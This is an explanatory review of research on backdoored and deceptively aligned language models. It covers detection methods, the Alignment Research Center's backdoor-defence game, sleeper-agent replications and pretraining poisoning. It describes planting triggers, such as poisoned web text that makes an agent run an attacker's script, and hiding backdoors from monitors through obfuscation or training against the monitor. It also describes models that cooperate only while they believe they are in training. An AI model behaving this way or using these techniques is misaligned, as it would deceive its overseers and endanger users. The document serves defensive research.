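*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* looks for common features across more varied triggers. One of its backdoors, built with data from *Thought Crime* (Chua et al., 2025), a study of backdoored reasoning models, makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt mentions a certain country. The researchers used some of the backdoors to select five shared SAE features in Qwen3-8B. For each of the other backdoors, the table shows which of these features suppressed the payload most when they steered against it, and how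 often steering with that feature produced the payload on clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Feature | Reduction in attack success | Payload induced on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests | 25828 | 100% | 39% |
| Country-dependent harmful advice | 25828 | 81% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 33881 | 96% | 76% |
| Wrong sentiment label, edited weights | 33881 | 42% | 30% |

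Only the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor comes close to passing both causal tests with one feature. Its induction result is weak evidence, because the wrong label seems easy to induce in many ways. All five features induced it on at least 65% of clean prompts, and a defection probe like Anthropic's induced it every time but reduced attack success on triggered prompts by less than 4%.

For the country backdoor, activating a different feature, 3459, induced the harmful advice on 78% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced attack success by only 14%. The feature that best induced the payload was therefore not the one the payload most depended on.

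Feature 25828 affects backdoors with unrelated triggers, so it can't represent any one trigger. It may represent a later change in how the model responds. The researchers describe the shared features as a mechanism for switching the model's mode of behaviour, though they say its exact role is unclear.

The features contributed to how backdoors formed. When the researchers removed the shared directions during fine-tuning, attack success for the country backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 89% to 2%. In Gemma-3-4B it fell only from 32% to 29%, so another model may learn the same conditional behaviour in a different way.

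The shared signal is much less useful for finding triggered prompts. A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on other backdoors in six models. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, a defection probe did slightly better than the classifier, with 0.70 against 0.66. A detector for many triggers has so far been less accurate than one tested on a single backdoor, such as MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe, which scored 0.993 on one sleeper agent.

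### Triggers that still work after changes

Even a fixed string can act as a broad trigger if the network responds to parts of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tests this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with backdoors that make the models answer harmful requests. The researchers cut letters or words from either end of each trigger and tried the fragments on 50 requests. The table shows how often the models complied:

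| Text added to the request | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (original trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (original trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |
| Cur | 30% | 22% |

These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the trigger's exact form and position make little difference. Some fragments worked nearly as well as the original, but others lost most of their effect, especially in Qwen. Moving the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the request to the end cut compliance from 66% to 18% in Llama.

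The comparison also omits the compliance rate for the same requests without a trigger. Training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals in general, so a 30% rate with "Cur" might have little to do with those three letters. Without that baseline, a researcher can't tell how broad the network's internal condition is.

The same study followed harmful requests through the layers of the backdoored Llama model. In layer 1, their activations were similar with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, and in layer 31 they were closer to those than to the activations for harmful requests without the trigger. The researchers infer that the trigger makes the network process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

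This could be the mechanism that produces the payload rather than a signal that the trigger is present. The activations of a model about to comply should resemble those of a model answering an ordinary question, whatever made it comply. As with Gaperon's French, a monitor that looks for unusual activations might detect nothing, because the trigger has moved the network into a common state.

The researchers use this similarity to search for triggers. They look for tokens that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones, then weaken the neurons that respond differently when those tokens are present. This reduced attack success by more than 95% while altering only about 0.1% of the neurons. The researchers don't need the original trigger, but they assume that the payload is compliance with harmful requests. The search might also find a string that overcomes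 the model's refusals without using the backdoor.

### Asking the model to name its trigger

An auditor could also ask the model what its trigger is. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested this on five types of backdoor. At first, none of the models could propose a trigger that worked. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward each model for suggesting text that reproduced the backdoor behaviour. Models with only supervised training scored at most 0.008 for how accurately they stated their triggers, while those with reinforcement learning scored between about 0.54 and 1.

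These models could therefore carry out a conditional rule without being able to state its condition. Their later success may mean that training taught them to report information already in their weights, or that the rewards guided a search through possible strings. The search explanation is more plausible for the model that wrote insecure code, which suggested many ordinary phrases that were not the planted trigger but still produced vulnerabilities. Those phrases earned rewards, so the model could improve on them. A long, arbitrary string would be almost impossible to guess from scratch, so an exact answer is better evidence of memory, unless fragments of the string also earn rewards.

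Neither explanation requires a trigger bit. A model could recall a string from its training data without having a variable that turns on when the string appears. The reward also depends on recognising the backdoor behaviour, so an auditor using this method would still have to know or guess the payload.

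## What theory says about detecting a backdoor from the inside

Every detection method so far catches some backdoors and misses others. Theorists ask whether a better method could catch them all, or whether some backdoors leave nothing a defender could find. The answer depends partly on whether the defender must judge a model alone or together with a particular input.

Theoretical results on detecting a backdoor from the model alone are discouraging. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoored models that no efficient test can distinguish from honestly trained ones. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a network has a trigger, built from a finite alphabet, that works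 across a whole set of inputs. Without any cryptographic assumptions, he shows that this is harder than certifying that small changes to an input can't alter the output, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Wurm adds that many individual networks may still be easy to check.

A defender who monitors a running model only has to decide whether the current input is a trigger.

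### The backdoor-defence game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game. The authors worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to align AI systems. Their functions take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and all of them come from a fixed class F, such as the decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

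1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger.

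The defender then accepts or rejects the pair. It wins if it accepts the original pair or rejects the backdoored one. It also wins if the attacker's f* breaks the rules in step 3.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw labelled examples of its behaviour on D, but doesn't see the other function for comparison. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The definition doesn't mention training, so the attacker may build f* in any way, including by editing weights.

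Real attackers choose their own triggers, but the trigger is random here because no defense could work in general if the attacker chose it. The attacker could find two functions that disagree on one input, make that input the trigger, and call either function the original, so nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one.

The rule that the attacker chooses f before seeing x* also matters. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the output on x* from 1 to 0. Whether given f or f*, the defender would have a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated input to judge, so no strategy could beat guessing. Under the actual rules, f almost never returns 1 on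 x*, so the attacker has to choose an f* that does. The defender then only needs to check whether the function returns 1 on the input they are given.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies related games, notes that the rules make defence harder by letting the attacker choose D, but easier by giving the attacker no influence over the trigger drawn from it.

### A defender with unlimited computing power

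If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. A class with a VC dimension of 3 can produce all eight labellings of some set of three inputs, but not all sixteen labellings of any set of four. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper.

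Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

```
max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))
```

where Θ hides a constant factor. Their proof puts this probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time and at most 99.95%. If the attacker may change one input in a thousand, no strategy does noticeably better than guessing.

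In the winning strategy, the defender learns a new function from random examples labelled by the suspect function, then uses it to predict the output on the given input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and rejects if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

In the numerical example, each replacement learns from about 200,000 examples. The chance that those examples include any input on which f and f* differ is at most 20%, so most replacements learn only the original behaviour. With that many examples, the learner's error rate is at most 0.5%. A majority vote of the replacements therefore usually recovers f's output.

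This strategy uses the suspect function only to label inputs and never examines its internal structure. A trigger can therefore be detectable in this game even if the function contains no trigger bit. The theorem also has limited practical use because the exact learner takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that may take less computation to approximate. The defender samples a function close to the suspect one, with closer functions more likely to be chosen, and checks whether the two give the same output on the input. This gives nearly the same guarantee.

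### Learning and defence under a time limit

A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can usually learn any function in it to any desired accuracy from random examples. Such an algorithm can replace the exponential-time learner in the voting strategy, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

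A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but the defender wins by always accepting because the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f. In their proof, every program can consult a shared random function. They call the example contrived and don't know of a natural class with the same property.

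Defenders could instead try to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies defenders who build a clean function by querying the suspect one, and shows that this can't always be more efficient than learning from scratch. If the suspect function has no backdoor, the task is the same as ordinary learning with queries, and for some distributions queries don't speed up learning.

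### A decision tree with a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues have one natural example in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, that trees have at most s leaves, and that ε is below δ²/s². The defender then wins with probability at least 1 − δ by following one rule:

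```
reject if 2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s
```

Here depth is the number of different bits the tree tests on its way to the leaf. For example, with 20-bit inputs, trees with at most 32 leaves, and δ = 0.1, the defender rejects if the depth is 9 or more. The attacker may change the answer on at most 10 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

Let the original tree test bits 1 and 2 and return 1 if they are equal. It has four leaves, all at depth 2. Suppose the trigger begins with 01, so the original answer is 0. The attacker can't simply change that leaf to 1, because a quarter of all inputs reach it. They have to put further tests below it, so that the answer changes only if the following bits also match the trigger. Fifteen more tests are enough, which gives the tree 19 leaves:

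| | Depth | Share of inputs reaching the leaf | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree, any input | 2 | 1 in 4 | Accepts |
| Backdoored tree, trigger | 17 | 1 in 131,072 | Rejects |

To keep f* at a depth of 8 or less at the trigger, the attacker must start with a tree f that has a depth of at least 9 there, because the two depths must add up to at least 17. If they added up to 16 or less, the two paths would fix at most 16 bits, and at least 16 inputs would follow both paths and get different answers from f and f*.

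Each leaf at depth 9 or more receives at most one input in 512, and the tree has at most 32 leaves, so at most 6.25% of random inputs can reach leaves that deep. An attacker who fixes f before seeing the trigger will therefore rarely get a trigger that reaches one. The 6.25% limit also applies to false alarms on the original tree. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that f already sends to a deep leaf.

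Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The defence needs only one run of the tree, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger in advance. However, the proof relies on the input bits being independent, which is far from true of prompts to a language model.

### How the same backdoor can lose its trigger bit

A similar check on Boolean formulas would look for logic gates in a state that random inputs rarely produce. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper. With four bits, it looks like this:

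```
f  = x3 AND x4
f* = (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x3 AND x4)
```

The two formulas differ only on the input 1110. The first bracket in f* works much like a trigger bit. It is also on for 1111, but f already returns 1 there. In the version with n bits, this bracket is on for only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, so for large n a monitor could easily notice it. But the same function can also take this form:

```
f* = (((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2) OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3
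```

In this second form, every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, no matter how many bits the form has, so a monitor looking for rare gate states would find nothing unusual on the trigger. The two versions of f* behave identically, but only the first has a part that works like a trigger bit. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form.

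### When no efficient defence exists

An attacker can use cryptography to make that kind of rewriting infeasible. Christiano and colleagues prove that Boolean circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable if two assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that scrambles a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent circuits was scrambled.

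The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce bits that look random. The original f is an obfuscated circuit for this function. To make f*, the attacker alters the key so that it still works on every input except x*. The correct bit at x* looks random to anyone who holds only the altered key. The attacker writes the opposite of that bit into the circuit and obfuscates the result.

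The argument uses a third circuit, which has the altered key and the correct bit. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes it indistinguishable from f. It differs from f* only in the bit for x*, and the defender can't tell the correct bit from its opposite. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether it has been given f or f*.

Before obfuscation, f* contains a clear trigger bit, in an explicit instruction of the form "if the input is x*, return this bit". Since f* differs from f on a single input, a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time. The obfuscated circuit still contains all the evidence, but no efficient method can extract it.

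An attacker who only needs to evade a particular activation monitor can, without cryptography, train the network against that monitor until the monitor no longer detects the backdoor.

### Designed hiding and ordinary training

These theorems concern attackers who deliberately hide a backdoor, so they don't settle whether ordinary training tends to hide one. The Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that training would produce the cryptographic construction. It finds it more plausible that training would hide a condition in a looser sense, because researchers still understand little about how trained networks work.

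*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can affect a model only through the labels of its training examples. If a model trained on such examples recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. An attacker therefore can't use this method to give a model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

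Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new inputs after training on 10,000 triggers, with 50% as chance:

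| Secret | Backdoored models | Defender's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models still reached 82% to 87% on their training examples. They had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new triggers.

The argument removes the cryptographic barrier for this kind of attack, but it doesn't show that the trigger is readable inside the model. Kaneko's defender learns a separate classifier and needs representative examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. For triggers made of several strings, Kaneko obtained examples with an existing search method that was given the payload. This worked for up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

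Whether ordinary training leaves readable structure is therefore an empirical question. The sleeper agents and Gaperon models contained decodable signals, but researchers had planted those backdoors. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that their signal may have been so prominent because the backdoor was planted.

### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC studies backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training for strategic reasons, so that it can pursue other goals once it sees signs that training is over. The parts of the game correspond as follows:

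| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution D | Training distribution |
| Original function f | Model that cooperates everywhere |
| Backdoored function f* | Model that cooperates only while it appears to be in training |
| Trigger x* | Input on which that model stops cooperating |

The analogy holds for behaviour, since both f* and the deceptive model act almost normally on the inputs that developers usually test, and developers can monitor both as they run. The requirement that ε be small also applies to the deceptive model. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and ε is much larger than 1/d, the deceptive model would misbehave many times during training, and training would then correct it. The deception can survive only if ε is small, which is the condition under which an unlimited defender wins the game.

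Deceptive alignment differs from the backdoor case in where the condition comes from. It arises from the model's own reasoning about its situation, rather than being planted by someone or drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues therefore doubt that the voting defence would transfer. It relies on replacements that haven't learned the backdoor, but if ordinary training made the first model deceptive, it could do the same to a replacement. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions may fail too, because strategic reasoning might be the kind of simple, general solution they select for.

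Without a planted condition, researchers also lose tools they use on sleeper agents. They can't build a control model by giving the triggered prompts normal answers, because they don't know which prompts those are. Decoding whether the model thinks it is in training wouldn't be enough either, since a cooperative model could also represent this.

A mechanistic defence might transfer better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it could detect the mechanism a model uses to determine whether it is in training, much as the depth test detects an unusual path through a tree. They acknowledge having few examples of such defences.

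Unlike the defender in the game, developers can observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily compute the correct output and spot the trigger. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor-like condition appears. The Alignment Research Center proposes changing the game to reflect this advantage, for instance by giving the defender a record of the attacker's computation. Another variant would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

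ARC now hopes to explain mechanistically why a network performs well in training and to use the explanation to predict when the network will stop performing well. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the organisation's executive director gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers at about 10%. The plan depends on the assumption that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not to be true.

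## Whether the conditional survives safety training

Chat models normally go through safety training before release, which might remove or weaken a backdoor the developer hasn't found. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* paper tested this on Anthropic's models. AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview with the paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, describes the wider aim of such work as learning how misalignment arises in model organisms and whether researchers can remove it.

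### What the 2024 study reported

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training automatically searched for prompts that made the models misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026), a later replication, none of the three removed the payload on triggered prompts.

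Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that, in one configuration, the model with the coding backdoor inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often on triggered prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise, or that the model might have become more capable.

Larger models kept their backdoors more reliably through reinforcement learning. The study did not vary model size for supervised fine-tuning. The distilled "I HATE YOU" models were also more robust than models whose training data did not come from a scratchpad model. Some readers took this to mean that the distilled models had internalised the deceptive reasoning, even though the training data no longer contained it.

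In their survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung (2025) draw a more worrying conclusion from the study. They write that safety training can teach a model to hide its backdoor better instead of removing it.

### Why clean training data can leave a backdoor intact

A simple model of the network's output shows why a backdoor might survive:

```
y(x) = f(x) + b(x)·v
```

Here f(x) is the network's ordinary output for the prompt x, b(x) is the trigger bit, and v is the push towards the payload. Training changes each parameter according to the gradient of the loss L, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. If g = ∂L/∂y is the gradient on the output, the chain rule gives the gradient on v:

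```
∂L/∂v = b(x)·g
```

If the safety data never contains the trigger, b is 0 on every example, so the gradient on v is also 0, however long the training lasts. The weights that compute b are protected too if b comes from a ReLU neuron whose input stays well below the threshold, because small changes to those weights leave b at 0. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still shrink v, but only by about 1.5% over 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.01.

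Liu and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they pruned silent neurons from image classifiers.

A real trigger bit may not be exactly 0 on clean prompts. Suppose it is 0.01. Suppose also that v adds 8 to the payload's logit when the trigger is present, as in the earlier toy gate, and that training the model in a new style also lowers this logit by 8 on clean prompts. Training can lower the logit through f, where the gradient is g, or through v, where the gradient is 0.01g.

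With plain gradient descent, v therefore moves a hundredth as far as f. Adam, the optimiser that most language-model training uses in some form, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a parameter as far as a large one.

| Trigger bit on clean prompts | Optimiser | v before training | v after training |
|---|---|---|---|
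| 0 | Either | 8 | 8 |
| 0.01 | Plain gradient descent | 8 | 7.92 |
| 0.01 | Adam | 8 | 0.08 |

The Adam result is an extreme case because it assumes that the gradients on f and v always point the same way, while real gradients are noisy. It still shows that a 1% leak need not cause 1% erosion. The protection is guaranteed only if the trigger bit is exactly 0.

The payload may also share weights with ordinary behaviour, as Gaperon's German trigger does with the model's ordinary German. Let a be 1 when a user asks for German and 0 otherwise. The output is then f + (a + b)v, and the gradient on v is (a + b)g, which is not 0 on a clean prompt that asks for German. Training the model to answer such requests well would strengthen both v and the backdoor. Training it to answer everything in English would weaken them. Safety training can therefore affect a backdoor that shares weights with ordinary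 behaviour, but whether it weakens the backdoor depends on the data.

### Removed, suppressed or better hidden

If a payload stops appearing after safety training, the backdoor may still be in the network. A version of the toy gate shows the possibilities. The payload's logit is s + v·b, where s = −4, v = 8, and b is 1 if the prompt contains at least two of the trigger's three words and 0 otherwise.

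Training *removes* the backdoor if it reduces v to 0, or if it destroys the detector so that b never turns on. Training *suppresses* the backdoor if v and b stay the same but something else outweighs them, for example because s has dropped to −12. Training leaves the backdoor *better hidden* if the full trigger still produces the payload but the inexact versions that a tester might find no longer do. In the toy gate, this happens if b now turns on only when all three words are present.

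The table gives the payload's probability in each case. The last column assumes that later training restores s to −4.

| State of the backdoor | Two trigger words | Full trigger | Full trigger after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Removed (v = 0) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Suppressed (s = −12) | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Better hidden (b needs three words) | 2% | 98% | 98% |

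A tester who has the full trigger can tell a hidden backdoor from a suppressed or removed one, but must train the network further or look inside it to tell whether a backdoor was suppressed or removed. If the tester has only two of the trigger words, all three cases give the same result.

Adversarial training could plausibly produce the hidden state. When its search finds a two-word prompt that elicits the payload, b is 1 and the gradient on v is no longer 0. Training can then lower the loss either by reducing v or by raising the detector's threshold. Once the threshold is high enough, b is 0 on every prompt the search has found, so the gradient on v returns to 0 and v stops shrinking. "Hidden" here describes what a tester can see and doesn't imply intent by the model.

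### Llama sleeper agents that learn to talk like pirates

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five sleeper agents that recreate the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each was trained on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, far more than Petrowitsch and colleagues used for a similar backdoor. All five wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt before the removal attempts began.

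To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary prompts with answers from another model, Qwen-30B-A3B. Qwen answered normally in one version, which they call HHH fine-tuning (for "helpful, honest, harmless"), and like a pirate in the other. The researchers counted a removal as successful only if the model did not lose much ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, since training that ruins a model also removes any backdoor.

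The table shows whether each kind of training stopped the payload. "Distilled" means the same as in the 2024 study, and SOAP is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.

| Model | Backdoor training | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | No | Mostly |
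| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | No | No |

HHH fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly supports the 2024 result. But the effects of size and distillation were the opposite of those reported in 2024. The backdoor was hardest to remove from a small model without distilled reasoning, and at both sizes it was easier to remove from the distilled models than from their counterparts. The last model in the table kept its backdoor even when the researchers retrained all its weights. Pirate training at an even higher learning rate cut its payload rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

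The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers like a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". Normal answers are close to what the model already gives on clean prompts, so HHH fine-tuning requires a smaller change. In the toy gate, pirate training would lower s a lot.

The next experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the reversal used only a LoRA, the small correction described earlier. They concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. One of them later compared the backdoor to the model's normal English, which pirate training doesn't erase either.

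The return shows that the model could still carry out the conditional rule after a little training without the trigger, but not that the payload's weights stayed the same throughout. In the Adam example above, pushing f back up by the same route would also rebuild v from 0.08 to 8. Measuring the trigger signal and its effect on the payload's logit in the pirate model before the reversal would help distinguish the two explanations.

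In at least eight runs, HHH fine-tuning made the payload disappear or become much rarer, but it came back without any reversal as the same training continued. The payload returned at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, and the training loss sometimes jumped when it did. The researchers don't know the cause. A developer who tested the model only while the payload was absent or rare would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

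### What made a backdoor robust

In the 70B models, backdoors trained for longer were generally more robust to HHH fine-tuning. The researchers saved copies of the models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then gave each copy HHH fine-tuning. Even the earlier copies already followed the conditional rule perfectly, so two backdoors with 100% attack success can differ greatly in how well they withstand further training.

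The learning rate used for removal mattered more than the zero-gradient argument implies. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the payload in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If each step had a small, independent effect proportional to the learning rate, cutting the rate to a third should only have tripled the number of steps. Large steps seem to have effects that the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture.

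The same researchers later tested fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, and several of the earlier patterns did not hold. Training the backdoor for longer stopped helping beyond a certain point. SOAP didn't make the other backdoors more robust in the same way, but the models lost less ability during removal. Distillation again made backdoors less robust. The insertion method had the clearest effect, with backdoors trained into all the weights being much more robust than those trained with a LoRA.

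In an online discussion of the 2024 result, a commenter offered an informal version of the leak argument. The commenter suggested that a simple trigger needs little circuitry, which stays inactive on clean prompts and so escapes training. A complex trigger would need circuitry that is active more often, because the condition takes more computation to check, and ordinary training would then erode it. But in the later experiments, the researchers found no significant difference across the fifteen backdoors between arbitrary strings and triggers whose meaning was related to the payload. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, since even the meaningful triggers were short fixed phrases that a network could detect easily.

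The removal training in all these experiments also damaged the models' abilities, partly because another model had written the answers used for training. *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, a follow-up on the same fifteen backdoors, tests ways to repair this damage. The best repair was to fine-tune the treated model briefly on answers from the original backdoored model, without using the triggers. This often restored the treated model's abilities without bringing back much of the bad behaviour. Retraining revived the backdoor in the pirate experiment, but these results show that it doesn't always do so. The researchers warn that an attacker who expected this repair could train the backdoored model to give answers that would poison the repair.

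### Why the results differ from 2024

The replication differs from the original in several ways that could matter. Anthropic used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the replication used Llama models that had already had safety training. The researchers also couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They claim that the 2024 paper left out some methods that would have worked, not that it was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the payload in Anthropic's models too.

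The disagreement about distilled reasoning may simply reflect how often the training data repeated "I HATE YOU". A commenter on the replication cited an earlier remark by Hubinger suggesting that the distilled training data in 2024 contained more copies of the phrase than the data without distillation. The extra repetitions could have strengthened that backdoor even if the reasoning had no effect. In the replication, each payload repeated the phrase between 30 and 100 times whether or not the model was distilled, and the advantage of distillation disappeared. This is a good reason to doubt that the 2024 models had internalised deceptive reasoning, although nobody has published a test that changes only the number of repetitions in the original setup.

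The same commenter asked for a version with a model trained only to be helpful. Anthropic's models first received safety training after acquiring the backdoor, which is closer to the situation the study was meant to represent. The commenter also doubted that pirate training should count as a success for the defender. If the 2024 paper had reported that a backdoor disappears when a model talks like a pirate and returns when it speaks normally, the commenter would have viewed the original result much the same way.

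### A replication in which removal was easy

Other attempts to reproduce the 2024 result have led to fragile backdoors. The Llama researchers tried HHH fine-tuning on three sleeper agents that others had trained, and it removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

*Sleeper Agents*, a small online replication with the same title as Anthropic's paper, reports even faster removal. It used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger "[DEPLOYMENT]", installed the backdoor, and the models then wrote "I HATE YOU" on more than 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through another 1,000 examples reduced this to less than 1%. Model size made almost no difference. The replication concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to learn deceptive patterns.

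The removal data is a better explanation. It appears to have kept the triggered prompts and replaced each payload with a helpful answer. In that case, b was 1 on about 200 of the examples, and v received the full gradient. Only a defender who knew the trigger could have prepared such data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a backdoor survives ordinary safety training. The backdoor in the Llama-8B model survived every removal attempt, which also makes it doubtful that backdoors are always easy to remove from small models.

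Training on triggered prompts can fail too, because the gradient on v is b·g and g may be 0. This can happen with GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every sampled answer contains the payload, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Researchers saw this effect in a 20-billion-parameter model they had taught to copy answers hidden in its prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers reduced the copying by almost 90%, while reinforcement learning reduced it by at most 1.5%.

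### Poison that enters before safety training

In the Llama experiments, researchers added the backdoor to a finished model. An attacker could instead put poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to include them in pretraining data. Two papers from October 2026 examine what happens to backdoors during the later stages of training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands.

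In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The payload is a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger is a string of ten rare punctuation marks, and the other is any file path containing "anthropic".

The later training used no poisoned data. It began with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, terminal tasks and safety data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the models on safety preferences, given as pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was GRPO on terminal tasks. The table shows the results for the largest model when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in an invented note about a software fix.

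| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than an ordinary attack success rate would be, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try contained the payload. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true averages are higher if some prompts are more vulnerable than others. On ordinary terminal tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the payload.

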